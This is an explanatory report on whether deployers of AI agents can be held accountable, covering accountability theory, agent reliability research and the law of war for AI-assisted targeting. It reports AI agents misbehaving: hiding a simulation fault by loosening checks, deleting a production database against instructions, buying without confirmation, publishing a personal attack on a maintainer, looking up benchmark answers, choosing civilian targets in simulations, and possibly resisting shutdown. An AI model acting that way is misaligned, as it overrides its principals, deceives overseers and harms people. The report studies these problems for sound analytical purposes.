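# Can governments and citizens hold the deployers of powerful AI accountable?

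## What does it take to hold someone accountable for an AI system?

AI accountability concerns who must explain what an AI system did, to whom, and what happens if the explanation is inadequate. Companies, public agencies and armed forces now connect AI models to weapons data, computer networks and other people's records, although nobody can predict exactly what a model will do with that access. One problem is how to make the organisation behind a harmful system answer for it afterwards, and another is whether anyone can restrict a risky use before it causes harm.

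### When output becomes an act

Suppose a hospital buys an AI model to help with patient files. A model is a trained AI system, in this report usually a large language model, that produces text, decisions or actions from its input. In the simplest case, a doctor pastes in a patient's notes and gets back a summary. If the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, the mistake does no harm until somebody relies on the summary.

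Now suppose the hospital connects the model to the records database, with permission to edit. This connection is a tool, meaning anything a model can operate beyond writing text. An agent is a model that has a goal ("clear up the duplicate entries") and tools, and carries out a series of steps with little or no approval of each one. If this agent merges the files of two patients who share a name, the allergy disappears from the record. The same kind of error that used to produce a bad sentence now changes a patient's file directly, without anyone having to read or believe what the model wrote.

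The second case is software that recommends targets to an army officer. This is a decision-support system, which means it cannot fire a weapon itself and the officer formally makes the decision. How much control the officer has in practice depends on whether they have the time and independent information to disagree with the software.

In both cases, the developer is the company that trained the model. The hospital and the army are deployers, because they put the model to use and decide which tools it gets. (A developer that runs its own agents is both.) The deployer's choice of tools matters a great deal, and an agent can do damage without obviously malfunctioning. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an agent whose job is to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could loosen the error tolerance or drop the check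 that reported the fault. The job would then finish, and the evidence of a problem with the physics would be gone. With read-only access, the same model could at worst have given bad advice.

### What accountability is

In everyday speech, "accountable" is mostly a compliment, meaning roughly "open and conscientious". The usual scholarly definition is narrower and comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government by the Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens's later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls the everyday sense accountability "as a virtue" and the relationship accountability "as a mechanism".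 This section uses only the second sense.

Bovens lists at least five kinds of accountability forum: political forums such as parliaments and voters, courts, administrative bodies such as auditors and inspectors, professional peers, and interest groups or the wider public. They ask for different information and apply different criteria, so conduct that satisfies one may not satisfy another.

Scholars have argued over whether accountability requires the possibility of sanctions or whether reporting and debate are enough. Bovens seems right that the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody ever uses, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences", because an ombudsman often cannot fine anyone but still gets people redress. On this definition, a company that publishes a long safety report is transparent but not yet accountable, because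 no particular body can question the company about the report and nothing happens if its answers are poor.

The definition also limits accountability to things that have already happened. A law that forbids hospitals from giving AI agents write access is a useful form of control, but no one has to explain their actions under it until someone breaks it. Control and accountability interact, because an organisation that expects hard questions later may be more careful now.

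Accountability is easily confused with moral responsibility, which depends on what a person knew, intended and could have done. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), a survey of how several disciplines use these words, repeats an example from the scholar M. J. Dubnick. A passenger leaves the seat between two strangers empty, and the strangers meet and later marry. The passenger is in a sense responsible for the marriage, but nobody will demand an account of it. Conversely, a records manager who tested the hospital's agent carefully may deserve no blame for the merged files but still owe an inquiry a full explanation. In war, this mismatch is called the responsibility gap when no person intended or could foresee the harm.

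Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. It can come with very little accountability, as when a hospital settles a claim without anyone explaining what went wrong. A minister who resigns after harsh questioning in parliament has been held accountable, even if he or she isn't liable for anything.

### Four tests

The accountability relationship Bovens describes can fail at several points, and each is a test to apply to a real deployment. A forum has to learn that something went wrong before it can ask about it, and it needs an actor to question. It also needs a standard to judge by, because otherwise its judgement is only an opinion. Finally, the actor has to face consequences for a bad answer.

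| Test | The agent merges two patients' files | The officer approves a wrong target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can anyone discover the harm? | Perhaps only when a patient gets the wrong drug | Perhaps only if survivors, reporters or an inquiry establish who died |
| Can they trace it to a person or body? | Requires logs of the change, and of who gave the agent access | Requires a record of the recommendation and of what the officer knew |
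| Is there a standard to judge it by? | Rules on medical records exist; how much testing is enough is less clear | The law of war exists; how far an officer may rely on software is less clear |
| Can someone impose a sanction? | An employer, a regulator or a court | A commander, a military court or, politically, a parliament |

Tracing who was responsible for a decision was hard long before AI. Many people and committees shape decisions in large organisations, and outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold accountable the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member, or each individual for their own part. The last option is the fairest and needs the most evidence. Courts often choose the organisation because that way they don't have to work out which official did what.

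AI agents make it harder to trace an action to the person responsible. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up their home internet. The assistant launches seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' systems. Three months later the FBI comes to their home because an agent in the chain used a defence contractor's network without permission. The logs contain only the name of a version of the assistant that no one claims. They call connecting each AI action to a human "thin" identification, and compare it to the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. They also point out that everyone who uses agents has a reason to want their own to be hard to trace.

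A sanction can take forms other than punishment. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies from work on public services: correcting the error, penalising those responsible, compensating the victim, and changing laws or procedures to prevent the failure from recurring. For the patient with the missing allergy, correcting the file probably comes first.

### Why the model cannot be the accountable party

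DeBardeleben argues against holding the model itself to account for the actions it selects, because accountability has to influence a decision before it is made. An employee who considers hiding a mistake knows that they could lose their job or licence if it is discovered, and that knowledge affects what they decide. A model has no job or licence to lose. Engineers can retrain it, remove its tools or shut it down, but these repairs give it no stake in what it does next. Even a model that correctly predicts that a looser tolerance will hide a fault may select that tolerance if its training or instructions reward finishing the job. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that operators start each new agent from scratch, so a penalty on one does little to deter the next.

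Some experimental evidence on threats bears indirectly on this point. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, gave five models 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, each 25 times under every wording of the prompt. The wordings included threats to shut the model down, punch it or report it to HR, and tips of up to a trillion dollars. Overall accuracy barely changed. However, one model gained close to 10 percentage points on the engineering questions when the prompt included a story about a mother's cancer treatment, and accuracy on individual questions rose or fell unpredictably by as much as 36 points. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and the test measured exam performance, not obedience to rules. The results suggest that threats are not a dependable way to change what an agent does, though they don't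 rule out that some threat could work.

Arbel and colleagues think the law should sanction AI systems themselves. They agree that harm must be traceable to humans but doubt that this is enough, because owners cannot foresee or watch everything an agent does. They argue that if a Wal-Mart employee kills someone, it would be perverse for the law to sanction only Wal-Mart. They propose an "A-corp", a corporation that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property and be sued, and each of its acts would need a digital certificate identifying the corporation. Agents need money and computing power for nearly any goal, so paying damages would set them back, and a competent system would take care to avoid it.

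This depends on the sanction continuing to bind the right party. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that a sanctioned agent could copy itself and take new credentials, much as the owners of a failed firm open a "phoenix company" to escape its debts. The certificate may help here, since a copy without it could not access the A-corp's assets. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that victims could end up suing an AI defendant with no money while its makers and users avoid liability. Compulsory insurance might fix that. DeBardeleben worries that a system with a real stake in its own survival also has a reason to resist shutdown and conceal its defects, which is harder to fix.

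No AI system currently has legal personhood, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misrepresentations. A company, like an AI system, cannot be imprisoned, but there are always identifiable people behind it.

DeBardeleben accepts the obvious objection to his argument, that nobody holds an autopilot accountable and the law should hold the firm liable instead. But he says this liability must take effect before any harm occurs, through limits on what the agent can change and records of what it does. Otherwise, liability only determines who pays for the harm and does nothing to prevent it.

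### Can there be cases where nobody is accountable?

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible however hard anyone tries. They searched one academic database, got 472 results, and kept 15 papers after screening and following citations. They also reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals (13 technical, 7 legal, 7 working on the social side of AI) that they had conducted for a broader project. From the papers and interviews they drew 20 conditions in nine categories, then sorted the conditions by what it would take to remove each one, as paraphrased below.

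| What removal would take | Conditions |
| --- | --- |
| Measures that already exist | Responsibility spread across one organisation; opaque systems; a responsible person without the authority to intervene |
| Existing measures for part of the problem, new arrangements for the rest | Blame-shifting; uncritical deference to the system; treating the AI as if it were a person |
| New laws, registers, incentives or oversight | Responsibility spread across several firms; agents that create further agents; market power; an unexamined belief that sanctions are impossible; staff who do not know the standards; untraceable causes; speed beyond human oversight; oversight that decays over time; talk of AI as ungovernable; profit ahead of accountability |
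| Clearer rules where rules exist; no remedy within the present arrangement where none apply | Unclear or missing regulation |
| Nothing | The AI is not a legal person that can bear sanctions; it is not a natural person; it cannot understand or learn from punishment |

A single institution, such as the hospital, could therefore deal with three conditions by itself and with parts of three more. It could name one person who answers for the agent, give that person the power to switch it off, and document the system. Counting opacity among the conditions a hospital can handle looks optimistic, because documentation can show what the hospital installed and tested, but not why a language model produced a particular output. Ten conditions need changes that one deployer mostly cannot make, and the firms that profit from the current arrangements will resist some of those changes.

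The three conditions that nothing can remove all concern the AI system as the accountable party. They matter much less when a forum seeks to hold a human or an organisation accountable instead, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest assigning liability to humans regardless of fault, or restricting deployment. A lack of regulation makes accountability hopeless only until a legislature passes some. The study therefore gives less support to "no one to blame" than its title suggests, and rather more to the view that somebody has to arrange for a responsible party in advance.

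Nguyen and colleagues used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, as their test case. One such agent proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After the project rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on one of the maintainers, under a human-looking identity. The harm was public at once, but nobody could identify the operator for more than a week. Other programmers judged the incident, and some online commenters took the agent's side. No legal remedy followed. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in the case, though they concede that OpenClaw's unusual autonomy may have raised the count. Three of the 17 would be present in any AI system.

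### Companies and states as deployers

When the deployer is a company, those who can hold it accountable are outside the company. Regulators can investigate, prosecutors can charge, injured people can sue, and the government can intervene before any harm occurs. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the AI developer Anthropic. According to DeBardeleben, the company could not check nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone. The government intervened even though Anthropic had reported low levels of misbehaviour in its own tests.

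No one is in quite that position towards the state. A defence ministry that deploys a targeting system may also have written the rules for such systems. It can rewrite those rules and classify the facts an outsider would need to discover a mistake. Often the state can't be prosecuted either. In 2007 Bovens reported that most European countries gave all public bodies immunity from prosecution. Britain, France and the Netherlands made an exception for local bodies, and only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted criminal liability for central government too.

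That leaves parliaments, civil and administrative courts, auditors, inspectors, the press and voters. Several of these are part of the state, and most depend on it for information. Whether they can hold the ministry accountable therefore depends largely on their independence from it and their power to make it hand over records. Many military deployments also involve both a company that supplies the model and a state that chooses the model's tools and targets, and each can blame the other when something goes wrong.

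## How much less predictable than capable are current models?

A model's capability is what it can achieve, usually reported as an average success rate on a set of tasks. Its reliability covers how consistently it performs across repeated runs and changed conditions, how predictable its failures are, and how severe they are. Predictability matters most for accountability. A hospital or a defence ministry that knows which tasks a model fails at can keep it off those tasks, and has no good excuse if it doesn't. If the failures follow no pattern, the deployer knows only that some will happen.

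An agent can look capable in tests and still do something in use that nobody wanted. An AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database (the live one a business runs on) although its instructions forbade this. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without its user's confirmation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University cite both cases as reasons to measure reliability separately from capability, which they did for 15 models.

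### Two agents that are both right 80% of the time

Suppose an airline tests two AI customer-service agents many times on the same ten tasks. Both succeed in 80% of their attempts, so their average scores are equal. The steady agent always completes eight of the tasks and always fails the other two, say a refund on a group booking and a change to a ticket bought with points. The erratic agent fails each of the ten tasks one time in five.

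Rabanser and colleagues distinguish such agents with a measure they call outcome consistency. For each task, they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then average the results over all tasks. A task that always succeeds (p = 1) or always fails (p = 0) scores 1. A task that succeeds half of the time scores 0, because past runs don't help predict the next one. The steady agent therefore scores 1, while the erratic agent, which has p = 0.8 on every task, scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.

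The airline can avoid the steady agent's failures by sending group bookings and points tickets to its staff. It can't do this with the erratic agent, which is equally likely to fail on any task. Staff would have to check everything, or the airline would have to accept an error rate of one in five.

The difference also affects any later inquiry. If the steady agent ruins a group booking, an investigator can ask why the airline let it handle group bookings when the trial had exposed the problem. If the erratic agent ruins one, the better question is why the airline deployed it at all, since the airline could have foreseen the rate of mistakes, though not that particular one.

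A high consistency score is not praise by itself. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the least accurate agent succeeds only 16.7% of the time but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, mostly by failing over and over. The number of runs matters too. The team's protocol has five runs per task, and with so few, an agent that in effect tossed a coin on every task would average about 0.2 instead of 0, because some tasks would come out 4–1 or 5–0 by luck. (An early version of the study was much too harsh instead. A statistical slip gave 0 to every task whose runs were not unanimous. Outside readers spotted it, and the final version uses the formula above.)

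### What the Princeton team tested

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The team ran them on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known correct results. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and can issue refunds, change bookings and cancel flights. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

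Where the provider allowed it, the team set the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. Any remaining variation had subtler causes, such as small rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is. The team then introduced faults, such as failed tool calls, with a probability of 20%, and changed the order of data fields or the format of dates. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reworded every instruction in five ways. After each task the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model checked the record of the run for broken rules.

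This gave twelve metrics along four dimensions. All run from 0 to 1, and 1 is best.

| Dimension | Metric | How the team scored it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
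| Consistency | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with faults divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with changed formats and tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Prompts | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
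| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher stated confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result (1 or 0) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

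An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help staff tell which 30% to check. Discrimination measures how well the ratings separate successes from failures. A score of 1 means every success had a higher rating than every failure, and a score of 0.5 means the ratings are about as useful as guessing.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. The team leaves safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still score well. Safety gets a separate score, which is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 on the airline tasks even though it broke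 a rule in 6.4% of them, with an average severity of 0.6, somewhat above "medium".

### What got better and what didn't

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily. Overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

Calibration did improve noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. The newest models also broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most models handled faults and changed formats well. Reworded requests caused more trouble, and how much varied a lot between models. Oddly, an agent may recover from a failed database call and then go wrong because a customer asked to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

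Consistency barely changed. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the team suspects that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

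Two OpenAI models show the pattern on the airline tasks. The figures come from Princeton's dashboard pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.872 | 1.000 |
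| Compliance | 0.949 | 0.936 |

Accuracy rose by 19 points, while outcome consistency rose by 0.034. With 26 tasks, a change in the results of a single task could account for the rise in consistency, and the small drop in compliance is equally uninformative. The level of consistency is more informative than the change. GPT-5.5 is almost exactly as accurate as the two imaginary agents, and its consistency of 0.829 is much closer to that of the steady one. Its results varied between runs on roughly a fifth of the tasks, and each of the other tasks always succeeded or always failed.

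GPT-5.5 scores lower for consistency on GAIA's more open-ended tasks than on the airline tasks, at 0.61 against 0.84, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. The score is an average over outcomes, actions and resources. Its accuracy on GAIA is 62.8%. Google's models were more consistent on GAIA, but their consistency improved much less than their accuracy. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google shows accuracy rising from 52.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 79.2% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, while consistency rose from 0.72 to 0.75.

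The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy is partly due to how the overall score is calculated. Robustness makes up a third of the average, and most models already score above 0.9 on it, so that third has little room to rise. The weak progress on consistency and discrimination is better evidence of a lag, because both had plenty of room to improve.

### Newer models and other tests

The study has other limits, most of which the team acknowledges. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. The team used only one scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and keeps track of its work) per benchmark, and a different one might change the results. A language model judged the safety violations and may have misjudged some. Running the models at zero temperature probably made the agents look steadier than they are in ordinary use. The study also covers everyday variation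 and faults but not deliberate attempts to trick the agents.

It also includes no models newer than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents, without OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tests agents on software engineering tasks that experts wrote for codebases unfamiliar to the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once, but only 9 of them on all five runs. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 36 at least once and 15 on all five. Opus 5.5 could do more but was less dependable, so a deployer would have to decide which quality it needed. A deployer who can check several attempts and keep the best would choose Opus 5.5. That kind of selection isn't possible when an agent changes live records, because its first attempt takes effect.

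Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, was the most erratic on individual tasks in that benchmark, yet its overall score varied least between full runs because the ups and downs on different tasks cancelled out. A deployer who repeated the whole benchmark and got nearly the same score could wrongly conclude that the model behaves the same way each time.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen show a wide gap too. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks and all ten times on about 36%. On the remaining 42% or so, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A buyer who sees the agent complete a task once therefore can't tell whether it would do so every time.

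### Why long jobs are worse

Agents work in steps, and small error rates compound. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the steps are independent, an agent will finish a 20-step job about 36% of the time (0.95^20). To finish 95% of such jobs, it would need to get about 99.7% of its steps right. Real steps are rarely independent. An agent may notice a mistake and correct it, or it may build the next ten steps on a wrong figure.

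METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has a measure that takes task length into account. It times skilled people on many tasks, then estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the model's success rate drops to 50%. The 80% time horizon is shorter, since it is the length at which the model still succeeds 80% of the time.

The gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons depends on how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). A model that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of a little over three hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes. METR estimates its horizons from test results, so actual ratios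 can differ. For a deployer, the 50% horizon is mostly a measure of capability, because few organisations would give a model a job it fails half the time. Both horizons are averages over tasks, so neither can distinguish a steady agent from an erratic one.

### Will better models simply become reliable?

A model that succeeds at everything is perfectly consistent, and it can report full confidence and be right. One could therefore argue that reliability will follow from capability and doesn't need to be measured separately.

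The formula for outcome consistency partly supports this, because high accuracy leaves little room for erratic results. An agent that is right 80% of the time can't score below 0.36, the score it gets when its errors are spread evenly across all tasks. At 99% accuracy, the lowest possible score is 0.96.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines CORE-Bench, a benchmark on which agents now do so well that accuracy no longer separates them. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent, both in its results and in the amount of text it processed. But stated confidence gave no usable warning of failure. It averaged only 32.1%, although runs succeeded 93% of the time on average. A deployer who sent every low-confidence result to a human would have had people checking work that was nearly all correct.

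Rabanser and colleagues reply that the objection holds only at perfect accuracy. Current models are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two models with the same imperfect accuracy can still differ as the steady and the erratic agent do.

The point about harder benchmarks is less convincing for a deployer with one fixed job. Merging a hospital's duplicate files doesn't get harder every year, and accuracy on that job may well rise until consistency hardly matters. But the hospital will probably also give a better model harder work, where the gap would reappear. Volume matters too, because an agent that is right 99% of the time and handles 10,000 requests a day makes 100 mistakes a day that someone has to find.

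How reliable an agent must be also depends on whether a person checks its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because a programmer reviews the output. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably otherwise may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised. The researchers suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real work.

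### Language models in simulated wars

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, studied how language models choose military actions. He ran 90 simulated crises in three regions of the world, in which GPT-4o (OpenAI), Gemini-2.5 (Google) and LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) acted for nations over several turns. Two of his metrics measure how often a model picks civilian targets and dual-use targets, which have both civilian and military functions. Two more measure how much harm to civilians it tolerates, using the average and the maximum of a simulated casualty value.

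All three models chose civilian targets, which breaks the rule in the law of war that attackers must distinguish civilian from military objects. Breach rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, so a test that stopped after a few turns would have missed much of the problem.

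These numbers are weak evidence of how any system now in military use would behave. Drinkall tested the public versions of models that are now old, without the additional training or restrictions that a military version might have, and he does not claim to predict how military versions behave. Ninety simulations is also a small sample, since an even split over three models and three regions gives ten for each combination. He did not score the models against correct answers, because a crisis rarely has one, so the results can't show whether a human staff would have chosen better.

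The differences between the models are harder to dismiss, because the models faced the same kind of crisis and one ordered almost four times as many civilian strikes as another. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. If so, an inquiry can ask the ministry which models it compared, what tests it used, and why it picked this one.

The question is practical because armed forces are buying such systems. Thunderforge, a US project that Drinkall describes, aims to use language models to draft operations plans and test courses of action in automated wargames.

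### What military tests can establish

In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) ask how much confidence such testing could justify.

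In their account, a case for fielding a system has three parts. The first is a claim, for example that the agent never passes on a target without two independent sources. The second is evidence, such as 500 test runs in which it never did. The third is an argument for why we can infer anything from those runs about the agent in a real operation. They think agents cause trouble for the argument. From a review of 240 documented testing practices, they drew eight assumptions that established methods make about the system being tested, and they conclude that agents weaken all eight.

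| What established testing assumes | Why agents strain the assumption |
| --- | --- |
| Testers can bound the range of possible behaviour | The agent finds its own route to a goal, so a sample of runs may not represent the rest |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The connections to other systems are fixed | The agent may pick up new tools or further agents after certification |
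| Behaviour repeats | A variation in one step becomes the input of the next |
| Test evidence stays current | An agent that keeps a memory changes from week to week without any official update |
| The objective stays the same | Goals may shift under operational pressure |
| Parts that work separately work together | Outputs that are valid separately can conflict, and new behaviour can emerge in combination |
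| A human can supervise the system | Opacity and delegation leave the operator with a poorer understanding and less time to step in |

This is a review of methods, not an experiment, so it doesn't measure how badly each assumption fails in a given system. The last row, on supervision, also deserves more attention. Richard and colleagues identify the problem but leave its assessment to later work, although human oversight is the safeguard that armed forces promise most often.

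Aviation aims for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which is too rare to verify by test flights alone. As a rule of thumb, after n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. So 130 perfect runs (five runs of 26 tasks) would rule out only failure rates above about 2.3%. Aircraft engineers can establish much lower failure rates because they can analyse how each part fails and how the failures combine. Richard and colleagues note that developers can't interpret the internal workings of their most advanced models, so they rely mainly on observing how a model responds to selected inputs.

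Watching a model only helps if it behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. A model that can recognise a test may follow the rules there and not elsewhere, in which case its clean record would only show how it behaves in tests. Small details can reveal a test. When the Princeton team audited its own set-up, it found that the file paths it passed to agents contained the name of the GAIA benchmark. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that in many cases agents had gone straight to websites that host the benchmark and looked up the answers. The team removed the name from the paths and blocked the sites. The episode shows that a test score can measure something other than the intended ability, though it doesn't show that any agent behaved more safely because it had recognised a test.

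Richard and colleagues think that broad claims, such as "this system is safe for command and control", lack support, but that testing could support narrower ones as methods mature. A military could define a limited mission and test the agent within it, judge the whole sequence of actions and not only the final output, build in limits that the software enforces while the agent runs, and measure how much results vary between runs. Some evidence will only come from use, so the decision to field an agent has to stay open to revision. For any remaining uncertainty, they want an expiry date on the approval and a named owner.

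## Who answers for an unlawful strike when AI helped choose the target?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, has no special rules for AI. It puts duties on states, commanders and anyone who plans or decides on an attack, whatever tools they use. The same rules therefore apply whether a targeting mistake began in software or with a misread map.

### What the law asks of an attacker

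Most of the rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, though customary law binds both to most of the same rules. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, lists war crimes and sets out what a prosecutor has to prove.

| Rule | Treaty articles | What it demands |
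| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinction | Protocol I, 48, 51 and 52 | Attack only military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects |
| Proportionality | Protocol I, 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage |
| Precautions | Protocol I, 57 | Do everything feasible to verify the target, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian |
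| Review of new weapons | Protocol I, 36 | Before adopting a new weapon, means or method of warfare, determine whether international law would prohibit its use |
| State responsibility | Protocol I, 91; Hague Convention IV of 1907, 3 | The state answers for all acts of members of its armed forces |
| Command responsibility | Protocol I, 86(2); Rome Statute, 28 | Commanders who know, or should know, of their subordinates' crimes must prevent or punish them |
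| Mental element of war crimes | Rome Statute, 8(2)(b) and 30 | A conviction usually requires intent and knowledge |

A strike on the wrong building isn't automatically unlawful. The law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them at the time, so a lot depends on whether they did everything feasible to verify the target. Under Article 52(3) of the Protocol, if there is doubt about whether the enemy is using a school or a house for military purposes, the attacker must presume that it isn't. A figure on a screen such as "headquarters, 94%" doesn't alone remove the doubt, because the officer also needs to know how often such figures are right.

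Misidentifying the building also makes the proportionality rule ineffective. If the records wrongly show a headquarters with no civilians inside, the expected civilian harm is zero and the strike passes the test.

It is unsettled whether targeting software is a "means or method of warfare" that needs a review under Article 36. The software can determine which building a missile hits, even though it doesn't fire anything, so it would be odd to review the missile's guidance system but not the software. But a review before adoption would miss later changes in an agent that keeps a memory.

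### An invented strike

Suppose an army uses an AI agent to prepare target lists. One database, last updated six years ago, lists a building as a militia headquarters. A newer one lists a clinic at almost the same coordinates. The agent treats the two entries as one site, keeps the military label and recommends the building. A captain with 80 recommendations to clear in an hour approves this one after eight seconds. The strike kills 31 patients and staff.

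The first of the four tests is whether anyone can discover the harm. The result is much the same for everyone involved, since even the army may see only a destroyed building from above. The other three tests give different results for different parties.

| | Can a forum trace the harm to them? | Is there a standard? | Can someone impose a sanction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Records show which model ran, but not why it merged the entries | The law of war says little about suppliers who don't knowingly assist a crime | Mostly through contracts and lawsuits |
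| Captain | The log holds a name and a time of eight seconds | Article 57 and the army's own code | Dismissal or a court martial |
| Commander | Orders on pace and staffing exist, if the army releases them | Article 57; command responsibility only if a subordinate committed a crime | Dismissal or a court martial, if superiors want one |
| State | The missile's type may be enough | Articles 48, 57 and 91 | Political pressure; rarely a court, unless the state consents |

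The captain is the easiest person to trace, but he would be hard to convict of a war crime. Article 8(2)(b)(ii) of the Rome Statute covers *intentionally* directing attacks at civilian objects, and the captain honestly believed the building was a headquarters. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it removes the mental element the crime requires. He may still have failed to take precautions, but he can reply that having only 45 seconds per target made further checks infeasible.

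That suggests holding the commander who set the pace responsible. But command responsibility requires a crime by someone under the commander's control. If the captain committed no crime, and the agent can't commit one because it isn't a person, there is no crime that the commander failed to prevent. A prosecutor would then have to show that the commander's own orders were criminal.

The developer is even further removed from the strike. Its engineers did not know about it, and the company will say that the army supplied the outdated data.

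The strongest legal case is against the state, because nobody has to find a guilty individual. The captain's acts count as the state's acts. The newer database listed the clinic, so the armed forces as a whole had the information they needed, even if the captain didn't. But the case lacks a forum that can compel the state to answer. The International Court of Justice can hear it only if both states consent, and injured people face separate obstacles when they claim compensation.

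### The argument that nobody is responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in a 2004 article, *The Responsibility Gap*. He argued that we normally hold a machine's operator responsible because the operator controls it, or its manufacturer because the manufacturer built in the behaviour. Neither reason applies to a machine that keeps learning in use, because the manufacturer can't predict how it will change and the operator can't control it closely enough to deserve the blame. Society then has to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

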